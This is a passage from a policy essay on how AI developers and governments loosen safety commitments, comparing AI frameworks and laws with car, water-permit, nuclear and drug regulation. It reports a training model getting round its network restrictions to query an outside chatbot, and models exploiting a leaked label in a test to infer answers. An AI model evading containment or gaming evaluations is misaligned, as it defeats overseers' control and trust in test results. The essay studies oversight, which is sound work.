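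Anthropic has followed several parts of the procedure. It named the danger, limited the change to a few users, kept watching them and reserved the right to restore the filters. However, its description doesn't state a limit on the added risk or report any results from attacks on an exempted account. Anthropic also decides for itself when to restore the filters, which is weaker than a trigger fixed in advance.

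Exempting a university laboratory from a filter avoids one of the hardest problems with removing it for everyone, which is establishing what the model could do in anyone's hands. The company mostly needs to know about the laboratory, and checking an organisation's identity and security is easier than ruling out a capability. The remaining risk comes from a dishonest employee or a stolen account. For the hypothetical biology filter, this would be a good reason to try exemptions first and narrow the filter for everyone only if many legitimate researchers still could not get access.

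OpenAI took a similar approach with Astra. It first gave a small group access for advanced cybersecurity work and planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. The company restricts these users on suspicion but asks for more evidence before it trusts others, which is the same asymmetry applied to people instead of models.

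Anthropic also says that it greatly reduced the number of wrongly blocked requests between its research on the filters and their launch. A company can sometimes do this by making the filter more accurate, so that fewer harmful requests get through too. But it can also do this by setting the filter to block less, which lets more harmful requests through. A lower rate of wrongly blocked requests is therefore evidence for loosening only if the company also reports how often harmful requests get through.

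### Moving the threshold instead

A company may also conclude that a safeguard is unnecessary because it has raised the threshold for requiring one. Suppose a model scores 52 on a test and the threshold is 50. Raising the threshold to 60 would put the model below it without any change in the model's abilities. Better testing that showed the true score to be 35 would also put the model below the threshold, but it would do so by giving the company a more accurate measure of those abilities.

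Raising the threshold can still be right. The company might run a study in which novices get help from a model that scores 52, and find that they do no better than novices with an internet search. That would be real evidence about what the score means, even though the model's score stays the same. But the company would have to cite the study as its evidence, not the new threshold.

OpenAI's biology tests show how uncertain these thresholds can be. To look for Critical capability in Astra, OpenAI used an older test and three new ones, on protein function, virus entry into cells and the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. Its system card says of each new test that setting a threshold "is difficult". OpenAI set provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all of them, usually by a wide margin. On the protein test, for instance,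 it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60.

The new tests replaced two that OpenAI had decided to retire. In one, the testers had left a label in the software that some versions of the model used to work out how many correct answers to expect. The other relied on a computer model's predictions instead of laboratory results. These are good reasons to drop a test. OpenAI had also begun preparing the replacements before it tested Astra. It reported Astra's scores on the old tests as well, and these were also below the thresholds, so the switch did not change the outcome.

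Whenever a company revises a threshold, it should apply the old and new thresholds to the same test results and publish both outcomes. If the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the outcome differs only because the threshold changed, and the company should explain what it has learned about the harm that a model at that level can do. It should also use the new threshold only for models it has not yet tested, unless that explanation would convince someone who doesn't know which model would benefit.

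OpenAI can follow this rule when it rewrites its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that the company presented its new safety measures as part of a general tightening, and the rewrite may turn out that way. People who had never seen a model like Astra wrote most of the old definition, and they may have drawn it badly. But Astra is now on record as Critical under that definition, so OpenAI can show what the revision changes by rating Astra under the new one too. This comparison requires a new threshold definite enough to apply, so a change like DeepMind's removal of its "2x" figure is a problem even for a company that doesn't intend to loosen anything.

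## What company rules and laws require before a commitment is loosened

Nothing requires OpenAI to rate Astra under both the old and the new definition. Companies have procedures for amending their frameworks, and the largest developers now also have legal duties. These rules mostly cover who approves a change and when the public hears about it, and they leave the company to decide how strong its evidence has to be.

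### The companies' own procedures

Anthropic has the most detailed procedure. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in its changelog. The rule does not require the company to give reasons for the change, though Anthropic usually gives some.

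It does not mention redlines either. Zhu counts five Anthropic revisions that were published with a redline, and the February 2026 rewrite, the company's largest loosening, is not among them. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, since nearly every line would be marked, but readers were left without the company's best tool for showing changes when they most needed it. No other company has published a redline.

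Version 3.4 is a small example of the procedure. Anthropic used to promise that all staff with regular clearance could read its Risk Reports without redactions. It now promises this for at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal redactions. In the changelog, Anthropic gives both rules and its reason for the change, which is that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change matters because employees who can compare the full report with the public one are a check on what Anthropic leaves out. The same revision also tightens the policy by requiring Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something.

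Two of Anthropic's rules treat loosening differently from tightening. The first is a promise not to lower its roadmap goals merely because it has missed them. The second covers safeguards already in use. Once a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or report noteworthy departures from it, and it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. The next report must discuss the departures, including temporary ones, and their effect on overall risk.

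This rule is sensible, but it could let a series of insignificant increases add up. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the policy does not require it to compare each one with a fixed date.

OpenAI's rules depend on which document it is changing. Seven officers or groups may propose changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for regulators, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material updates to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes the changes and its justifications within 30 days. The section describing this process is titled "Update and approval process" but does not name an approver. The same rules apply to loosening and tightening a commitment.

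The remaining companies have said less. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the Chief Responsible AI Officer had to review updates before the company adopted them. Microsoft also acknowledged there that better science might add requirements or make existing ones unnecessary, which is close to the view that loosening and tightening deserve the same standard. Meta and Microsoft published changelogs with their 2026 revisions, Google DeepMind wrote a short post, and xAI published nothing. None of the six companies appears to require stronger evidence for loosening a commitment than for tightening one.

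### Anthropic's promise not to go backwards

The closest thing to a ban on loosening is Anthropic's promise about its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says the specifics may change, but "we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time".

The promise has a fixed baseline, at least for the filters, which must be as robust as the first ones Anthropic used. A long series of reductions would therefore break it even if each were trivial. Anthropic can still replace a filter with a cheaper one if the new filter is as hard to defeat, and outsiders could check this by running the same attacks on both.

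It is harder to say how far the promise binds, because a footnote says that the column containing it summarises commitments from other parts of the policy and from related documents, and should not be read as indicating "any separate or additional plans". The closest commitment elsewhere in the policy is the much softer one about making a strong attempt, and Anthropic could argue that the promise amounts to no more than that. An ordinary reader would take "we will maintain" at face value, but the policy leaves judgement calls about its meaning to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who works for the company.

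Anthropic also doesn't say how it measures robustness, and risk can rise even if robustness stays the same. Suppose a filter still lets through one attack in 1,000, but a new model's answers are three times as likely as the old model's to lead to a working weapon. The risk has tripled, even though the filter is as robust as before. Anthropic expects to keep meeting a broader standard, that its models not make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

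Finally, the board can delete the promise by the same procedure it would use to make a minor correction. But the promise does make a retreat visible, because while it remains in the text, Anthropic cannot openly weaken these protections without either breaking it or changing the text in public.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI had not published its rewritten Preparedness Framework by 5 December 2026. In August, it said it would "evolve" the framework to bring its new safeguards together, but gave no date. When it designated Astra Critical on 1 September, it was still applying the April 2025 version.

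The closest substitute is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and explains which safeguards matter most at each stage. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access and has built a control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

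These measures are a considerable tightening, but an account of current practice, unlike a framework, can go out of date without anyone amending it. One incident raises doubts about the 30-minute limit that OpenAI set in August for dealing with highest-priority alerts. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September a model in training got round its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. The alert may not have been highest-priority. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, which was well beyond what the 30-minute rule required.

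California's law may not require OpenAI to justify the rewrite when it appears, because OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as the document that satisfies the law. But the two overlap. For example, the top cyber tier in the governance framework has almost the same definition as Critical in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI raises that threshold in both documents, it will have to publish its reasons for changing the governance framework. It could avoid this by raising the threshold only in the Preparedness Framework, but the two would then contradict each other.

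The two documents differ more in the consequences they attach to the thresholds. In the governance framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Its promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model is in the Preparedness Framework instead, so OpenAI could probably drop its most demanding commitment without triggering the legal duty to explain a revision.

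### What the laws require

Most of the duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. If it makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

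The law does not set a standard for the justification, so a single sentence might be enough. It treats loosening and tightening the same way. The state's attorney general can sue a company that publishes nothing or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An honest but weak reason therefore poses no legal danger to the company, because no official has the power to reject it.

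SB 53 gives a company 30 days after changing a commitment to publish its reasons, so the company can act on the change before explaining it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it released the first model the standard applied to. Under SB 53, a company that did the same could publish its reasons as late as 22 days after the release.

Enforcement may be the weaker point. Zhu found no explanation for xAI's revision of 30 June 2026. If xAI uses that document to comply with SB 53, a justification for the change was due by 30 July.

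The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with revenue of $40 billion a year earns that in about 13 minutes.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to prefer loosening. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so adding a commitment increases its legal risk and removing one reduces it. The company must justify a material change in either case. A company that wants to protect itself will keep its legal document modest and put its more ambitious promises elsewhere, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate documents for regulators.

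The European Union's Code of Practice sets out one way for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to comply with the AI Act. Companies can choose not to sign it, but they must then show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

When a signatory updates its framework, it must write a changelog explaining how and why it changed. It must also give the full updated framework to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, within five business days of confirming the update. The public may get only a summary. The Code doesn't require stronger reasons for loosening a commitment than for tightening one, but it requires the framework to remain at least state of the art, and a serious loosening could violate that requirement.

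The AI Office is the only regulator of the three that can challenge the substance of a framework. It cannot veto an update in advance, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.2 billion.

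The Code also requires companies to assess four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, and they cannot drop any of the four by revising their own policies. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, but a year later it had to include harmful manipulation in the governance framework it wrote for the EU. The framework did not restore the earlier tracking. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Still, the Code made OpenAI address a subject it had dropped, without relying on a rule about loosening commitments.

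A minimum helps only if it is high enough. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels.

The Code comes closest to setting a standard of evidence in its rules for "similarly safe or safer" models. A company may do less work on a new model, including skipping some outside evaluation, if it compares the model with one it has already fully assessed and three conditions hold. The company must not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause harm, the new model's scores on a set of quick tests must be no more than negligibly higher, and the company must not know of any other difference that would increase the risk. OpenAI also uses this rule to decide whether it must update a model's safety report, a question it reconsiders every six months.

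This rule resembles a non-inferiority test with a margin close to zero. It is a good template for rules on loosening commitments, because the company has to show that the new arrangement is no worse before it gets the lighter duty. However, a clean result from a quick test has all the usual weaknesses, and the rule covers only the assessment of particular models. A company does not have to pass any such test to delete a commitment from its framework.

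New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature passed a stronger version in June 2025, which banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators bring it closer to California's SB 53. The amended Act drops the ban and lowers the maximum fine to $3 million. Its rules on revisions follow SB 53's, but it also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

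| | California, SB 53 | EU, Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must produce when it revises its framework | The new text and a justification, within 30 days | A changelog saying how and why, with the full text to the AI Office within five business days | The new text and a justification, within 30 days |
| Stricter for loosening? | No | Not directly, but the framework must stay state of the art | No |
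| Who can reject a weak reason | Nobody, unless it is false or misleading | The AI Office can find that the framework is inadequate | Nobody directly, though the new office can make further rules |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Whether companies should have to list every change

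Zhu argues that these laws require the wrong document, because a justification can explain why a framework changed without identifying every change. Zhu would also require companies to list every material change to a commitment.

SB 53 makes the problem worse by not defining "material modification". The law applies materiality to the framework as a whole, rather than to single commitments as Zhu does. A company that deletes one promise could therefore decide that the framework has not materially changed and publish no justification. The EU requires companies to describe how the framework changed, which comes closer to a list of changes, but a general description would probably be enough.

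The entry about staff access in Anthropic's latest changelog shows that listing loosened commitments would take little work. In two sentences, it includes the old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change. It lacks only a plain statement that Anthropic had loosened the commitment.

The easiest objection to answer is that a list would help thieves or other attackers by showing which protections a company had dropped. SB 53 already lets companies redact information for security reasons if they describe and justify the redaction, and the same rule could apply to a list.

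Important changes could also be hard to find in a long list. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite contained 86 material changes by Zhu's count, and few people would read that many entries to find the one about pausing. A company could put the most important changes first. It would still be choosing what readers notice, but critics could find the other changes without comparing two long documents line by line.

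The more troubling objection is that companies would change how they write commitments, because labelling a change "weaker" creates a record that journalists and lawyers can use. They could make fewer commitments, or word them so generally that they could later change their practices without changing the text. SB 53 already gives companies a similar incentive, and nobody has measured its effect. A law could reduce the problem by requiring only the old and new wording side by side, without a label. That would lose some of the benefit, because readers of Anthropic's redlines sometimes cannot tell whether a change weakens or strengthens a commitment.

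Outsiders can list the changes themselves, as Zhu did, and the cost of such work is falling. That may weaken the case for requiring companies to do it, but outsiders need both versions. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog describing four versions, and Zhu reports that the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosts them, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. A duty to keep every past version public would cost almost nothing and is hard to object to. It should probably come before a duty to list changes, because it would make false lists easy to catch.

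Neither duty would raise the standard of evidence, because a company could comply fully by listing a loosening accurately and giving a poor reason for it. The list would still matter, because people have to notice a change before they can ask for evidence about it.

### When governments loosen their own rules

Governments that ask companies to justify their revisions have also loosened rules of their own, and the evidence they offered was no better.

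In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for credit. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026. Under the proposal, they would apply once technical standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and the member states later agreed to those two dates but dropped the link to standards. The duties on general-purpose models, which the Code covers, stayed in place.

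The Commission's main reason was that the standards were late and many member states had not yet appointed the authorities that were supposed to enforce the rules. Companies would have had to follow the rules without knowing what counted as compliance. Anthropic made a similar complaint about its own higher safety levels. In both cases, there was good evidence that the old rule was hard to follow.

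There was much less evidence about how the delay would affect the people the rules protect. The Commission estimated that its whole package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. It published a staff paper instead of a full impact assessment, and gave no comparable estimate of the harm that another 16 months without the rules might cause. Perhaps the harm would be small, since existing laws on discrimination and data protection still apply. But the Commission estimated the savings and not the harm, and critics object to the same pattern when companies revise their frameworks.

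If the rules are delayed because the standards are not ready, the delay should end when they are. The Commission's original plan would have done this, and in that respect it was better than the final one. The final plan's fixed dates make planning easier for companies, but the rules will stay suspended even if the standards arrive early.

The United States loosened its rules faster and explained less. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, in an order that also cancelled dozens of others.

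Three days later, a second order stated that existing AI policies acted as barriers to American innovation. It cited no study of what the reporting had cost or revealed. It directed officials to review all actions taken under the 2023 order and identify any that hindered innovation. That review might have produced evidence for or against revoking the 2023 order, but the president had already revoked it.

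The revocation has a defence that no company can offer. The Republican platform promised it in July 2024, so voters knew about the change six months in advance and elected the candidate who proposed it. That is a good argument about who should decide, but it doesn't show whether the reports were useful. The practical loss may also have been small, because the Department of Commerce proposed detailed reporting rules but never finished them. But the reporting requirement was the kind of process rule that Casper and colleagues would protect most strongly, and revoking it left the government with less information for judging later decisions.

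A government can often change an existing arrangement more easily than a company with a careful board can. If loosening is to require a higher standard than tightening, that standard would have to apply to government rules too, and no one in Brussels or Washington has proposed that.

### Pending US bills and OpenAI's proposed limits

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who would have to produce the evidence.

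Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The company would carry the burden of proof for each release, and it would benefit less from quietly weakening its own framework because the regulator would still have to approve the model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, a regulator would find it harder to explain why a weaker safeguard was unacceptable, and in practice might have to show that the model was dangerous.

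The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Of the three, it raises the question of loosening most directly, because somebody would eventually ask for a higher limit. Evaluators who had watched the company's tests could judge that request better than an official reading the company's summary. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, by which time companies would have released several more generations of models.

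On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that adequate safeguards were in place before going further. The burden of proof would fall on whoever wanted to raise the limit, as people who want stronger evidence for loosening would prefer. If the evidence were unclear, developers would have to wait.

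The proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass it. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Developers could use these measurements to decide when to stop, but they would need different evidence to show that continuing was safe.

OpenAI's leaders want the limits to evolve as confidence in safety improves and as human capabilities grow, so either change would raise them. People who work with AI tools can already do more than they could a year ago, so a limit defined by human ability might rise because the models had improved, even if nobody had learned anything new about controlling them. To prevent this, the agreement would have to require evidence about safeguards before any increase.

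OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model. Its release of Astra, which was harder to monitor than its predecessor, shows why the passing mark matters. Under the proposed agreement, developers would have to decide in advance whether, and to what extent, good behaviour in tests can make up for weaker monitoring.

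## How other fields judge a request to loosen a safeguard

OpenAI's proposed limits would need a rule for deciding when the evidence is good enough to raise them. Governments already have such rules for cars, rivers, nuclear reactors and medicines. These rules place the burden of proof differently, and only some treat loosening more strictly than tightening.

### Cars, swearing and the duty to explain

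In 1977, the US government required carmakers to fit new cars with restraints that work without any effort from the passenger, either airbags or automatic seatbelts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) expected these to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, with the car industry in trouble, NHTSA cancelled the requirement before it took effect. The agency had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA said it could no longer predict enough benefit to justify spending about $1 billion.

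In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), the insurer State Farm successfully challenged an agency's decision to cancel a car safety rule. Carmakers wanted the U.S. Supreme Court to judge the cancellation as leniently as a decision never to make a rule. The Court instead applied the same test it applies to adopting a safety rule, which requires the agency to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice.

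NHTSA failed this test. If detachable belts would not work, the obvious alternative was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective, but it never discussed that option in its explanation. All nine justices faulted this omission, and five also faulted the agency's reasoning about the belts. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary ones. NHTSA could reasonably discount the surveys, since the cars in them would not start until the belt was fastened and their buyers were unusual. But it had ignored inertia, which favors automatic belts because a driver needs to reattach the belt only once to be protected on every later trip.

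The carmakers also argued that "substantial uncertainty" about a rule's benefits was reason enough to cancel it. The Court accepted that an agency may cancel a rule because of serious uncertainty, but said the agency must explain the evidence it has and should generally explain why it is cancelling the rule before looking for more evidence.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision raises a similar question about alternatives. The company argued that it could not reach its highest security levels without government help. That is a reason to drop the promise to pause at those levels, but Anthropic also dropped it for the ASL-3 standard, which it had already put into practice. A judge following *State Farm* would ask why Anthropic had not kept the promise for ASL-3. Anthropic might be able to answer with its argument about rivals, but not with its argument that the standards were impossible to meet.

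State Farm's victory did not bring the restraints back quickly. The Court could only send the decision back to the agency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Secretary of Transportation then required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986. The phase-in began five years after the original starting date.

In *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the tightening of a safeguard. The commission, which regulates broadcasting, had long tolerated a single swear word on air, but in 2004 it decided that even one could break the law. An appeals court required the commission to show why its old reasons no longer held and why the new policy was at least as good. The Supreme Court rejected this higher standard by five votes to four. It held that an agency must acknowledge that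 it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but need not prove that those reasons are better than the old ones.

The Court said an agency may owe a fuller explanation when its new policy rests on facts that contradict those behind the old one, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought *State Farm* already required more of any agency that changes its policy.

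These exceptions fit the AI cases well. When Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as a trigger for ASL-3, it said its belief about the danger had changed, so it would have had to explain what was wrong with the old belief. When it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, it would have had to address the people who had chosen jobs or political strategies because of that promise. Zhu also found 118 changes that companies never mentioned. Those would fail even the basic requirement, since an agency may not abandon a policy silently.

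*Fox* also separates evidence that an agency could easily get from evidence that nobody could. The commission did not need a study of how swearing affects children, because no one could deliberately expose some children to it for years and shield others. NHTSA could not give that reason for ignoring airbags. Similarly, no AI company can run a controlled trial of a catastrophe, but it can measure how often attackers get past a filter. It is fair to demand that measurement before the company removes the filter.

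American courts check an agency's reasons but leave the decision to the agency, so they usually accept a mediocre but honest reason. Even this mild check depends on someone being able to sue, as an insurer could sue NHTSA. Nobody can sue an AI company just for explaining a revision badly, and California's law does not change that.

### Water permits and a closed list of excuses

A factory or sewage works in the United States needs a permit to discharge pollution into a river, and the permit limits the amount. In 1987, Congress added a rule against weakening these limits, section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act. Elder explains in *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules* that the rule covers two kinds of limit. The first is a limit that an official set by professional judgement before the government issued a weaker national guideline. The second is a limit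 set to protect the quality of a particular body of water, which officials can sometimes relax under a separate provision.

Otherwise the permit holder needs one of the reasons listed in the U.S. Code (2018). The table pairs each reason with the nearest AI case.

| Accepted reason for a weaker limit | Nearest AI case | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| The plant has changed materially and substantially since the permit, in a way that justifies the weaker limit | A company withdraws the feature that a filter protected (invented) | Yes, if the danger went with the feature |
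| New information would have justified a weaker limit at the time | Anthropic's changed belief about self-copying | Only with the analysis behind the belief |
| The official made a technical or legal mistake in a judgement-based limit | Anthropic's sixfold safety margin, which it later said nobody knew how to set | Perhaps |
| Events outside the holder's control make the change necessary, and no remedy is reasonably available | Anthropic's argument in 2026 about reckless rivals | Not then, since Anthropic said the situation had not yet arisen |
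| The holder has obtained a modification under certain other sections of the Act | OpenAI's clause about rivals' releases | Only if OpenAI met the clause's conditions |
| The holder installed the required equipment, ran it properly and still missed the limit | Anthropic's higher security levels | No, because Anthropic had not built them |

The rules are stricter than the list suggests, because "new information" excludes revised regulations, guidance and test methods. A plant can't get a weaker limit just because a new test gives a lower reading. AI companies often replace their tests, and a similar exclusion would stop a company from dropping a safeguard just because its model scored lower on a new test, which might be worse at finding the danger. The exclusion would sometimes be too strict, since a better test can show that the old one exaggerated the danger.

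A plant that tried and failed gets relief only down to the level it actually achieved. Anthropic finished one round of its three-monthly tests three days late. On that ground alone, it could have asked for an interval of three months and three days, but it chose six months. (Its other reason, that frequent tests crowded out thorough ones, would have had to qualify as new information or a mistake.)

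Whatever the reason for loosening a limit, the new limit must still be at least as strict as the current national guidelines, and it must not cause the water to violate its quality standard.

Officials decide whether an excuse for loosening a plant's limit applies, and the plant's profits are not among the accepted excuses. The rule is therefore close to what people want when they ask for stronger evidence to loosen an AI commitment. It also has the drawback that Karnofsky fears, because a plant that knows a strict limit will be hard to undo has a reason to fight it from the start. But the plant needs a permit to operate, so it can't respond by promising nothing. An AI company can leave a voluntary commitment out of its framework, so a strict rule against loosening would work better on commitments that the law requires.

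### Nuclear plants, where tightening carries a burden too

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has separate rules for imposing a safeguard on an existing plant and for letting the plant remove one. To add a requirement, the NRC must normally show, under the *Backfitting* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. The owner has already built the plant to one set of rules, and rebuilding is expensive.

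The burden does not apply when the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, or to make a plant comply with existing rules. If adequate protection is at stake, the NRC must act regardless of cost. An earlier version of the rule was less clear about this, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987) because it improperly let the agency consider economic costs. The NRC issued a new version the following year.

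The rule came under strain after the Fukushima accident in 2011. An NRC table shows how the agency justified three of the orders that followed. In 2012 it ordered stronger containment vents as necessary for adequate protection, and in 2013 it justified a more demanding version as a substantial improvement worth its cost. It required new instruments for spent fuel pools under an "administrative exemption", on qualitative grounds. The agency could therefore tighten requirements quickly when it wanted to, partly by exempting itself from its own test.

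A nuclear plant that wants to loosen a safety requirement follows the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. The plant has to justify its risk assessment, maintain several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, keep any added risk small, and monitor the results.

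The main measure is core-damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that badly damage a reactor's core. The guide sorts requests into three regions, with frequencies shown here per million reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year).

| Region | Added core damage | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| III | Less than 1 | Considers the request without requiring the plant's total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 100 |
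| II | 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the total is below 100 |
| I | More than 10 | Would not normally consider it |

Suppose a plant may run for three days a year with a backup generator out of service, and it wants to extend this to fourteen. (The plant and its numbers are invented.) Its core-damage frequency is 40 per million years when the generator is available and 160 when it isn't. The extra eleven days would add

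(160 − 40) × 11/365 ≈ 3.6 per million

This puts the request in Region II. The plant's total would rise from about 41 to about 45, well below 100, so the NRC could consider it. If the plant also brought in a portable generator that held the frequency at 70 during repairs, the addition would fall to 30 × 11/365, or about 0.9, and the request would move to Region III. The plant must also meet a second set of limits, ten times lower, for accidents that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can get to safety.

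If the plant then made twelve requests that each added 0.9, every one would fall in Region III, although together they would add 10.8 and belong in Region I. To guard against this, the guide says that the plant's risk model should include its earlier changes and that the plant must list any the model omits. But the guide sets no fixed limit on the sum of many small increases. In principle, about 65 such changes could take the plant from 41 to 100 before its total alone became a reason to refuse more. To stop them sooner, the NRC would have to notice the trend and object.

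The guide acknowledges that the NRC could have let plants remove anything that was neither required for adequate protection nor worth its cost. The NRC instead allowed only small increases in risk, because of uncertainty and because new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. This reasoning follows the principle about danger and safety, under which doubt counts against removing a safeguard.

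Together, the two nuclear rules also tend to preserve whatever is already in place. Suppose a device would prevent 20 core-damage accidents per million years, but costs more than that benefit is worth, and the plant is adequately protected without it. The NRC can't require a plant to install the device, but it also wouldn't normally consider a request to remove one already installed. Two otherwise identical plants could therefore differ indefinitely. That difference may be reasonable for equipment already paid for, but it is harder to defend for an AI safeguard that costs the same to run every day.

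Under the guide, a plant should also use the same analysis to look for requirements to tighten. AI companies could easily do the same. If a company reviews its filters and finds only ones to relax, it probably hasn't looked very hard for ones to tighten.

### Drug trials and the slow decline of a standard

Regulators often approve a new drug that is slightly less effective than the old one, if it has another advantage such as milder side effects. The company must show in a non-inferiority trial that the new drug is worse by no more than a margin fixed beforehand. To set the margin, the company needs to know how effective the old drug is.

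Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of patients recover from an infection without treatment and 80% recover with the standard drug. The standard drug adds 20 percentage points. The company and the regulator agree that a new drug must keep at least half of that benefit, so the margin is 10 points.

In a trial with 400 patients on each drug, 80% recover on the old one and 78% on the new one. The standard error, which measures how much this gap of 2 points could vary by chance, is

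√(0.80 × 0.20/400 + 0.78 × 0.22/400) ≈ 0.029

The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors, or 5.6 points, on either side of the observed 2-point gap, so the true gap could be as large as 7.6 points. That is inside the margin, so the new drug passes. With only 100 patients on each drug and the same recovery rates, the true gap could be as large as 13.3 points, and the drug would fail.

A small trial therefore hurts the company that asks for the change. In an ordinary comparison it would help the company, because the trial with 100 patients would show no statistically significant difference, and a careless reader might conclude that the drugs were equally good. An AI company would make the same mistake if it relaxed a filter because a small test showed no significant rise in successful attacks.

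Sloppy work makes a bad drug look acceptable. If the new drug is really 12 points worse, it should fail. But if 30% of the patients in both groups never take their pills, the expected gap shrinks to 8.4 points, and the drug would probably pass a large enough trial. In the same way, two filters look alike if nobody tries seriously to get past either one. Testers should first show that their attacks can detect a filter they know to be worse.

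Statisticians call the larger danger "biocreep", a gradual decline in effectiveness over successive approvals. Suppose each new drug's true recovery rate is 6 percentage points lower than the last one's, and each company compares its drug only with the most recent one. With 2,000 patients on each drug and a margin of 10 points, the first new drug has about an 85% chance of passing, and the chance that three in a row pass is about 50%. If all three passed, the recovery rate would fall from 80% to 62%, barely better than no treatment, even though every trial was honest and every regulator followed the rule.

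The remedy is to compare each new drug with the best original one, or with no treatment where that is ethical. Anthropic's promise to keep its chemical and biological filters as robust as its first ones uses the same kind of fixed comparison. Doctors often can't leave a sick patient untreated, but an AI company can switch a filter off in a sealed test and measure its full effect. The Hugging Face breach shows that such tests must be well sealed.

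### What carries over to AI

Engineers estimate a reactor's core-damage frequency with a model of more common failures, such as pumps that do not start and valves that stick. They have long records of these failures, even though core damage itself is very rare. AI companies can collect similar figures for parts of their safeguards, such as how often a filter misses an attack or how quickly staff respond to an alert.

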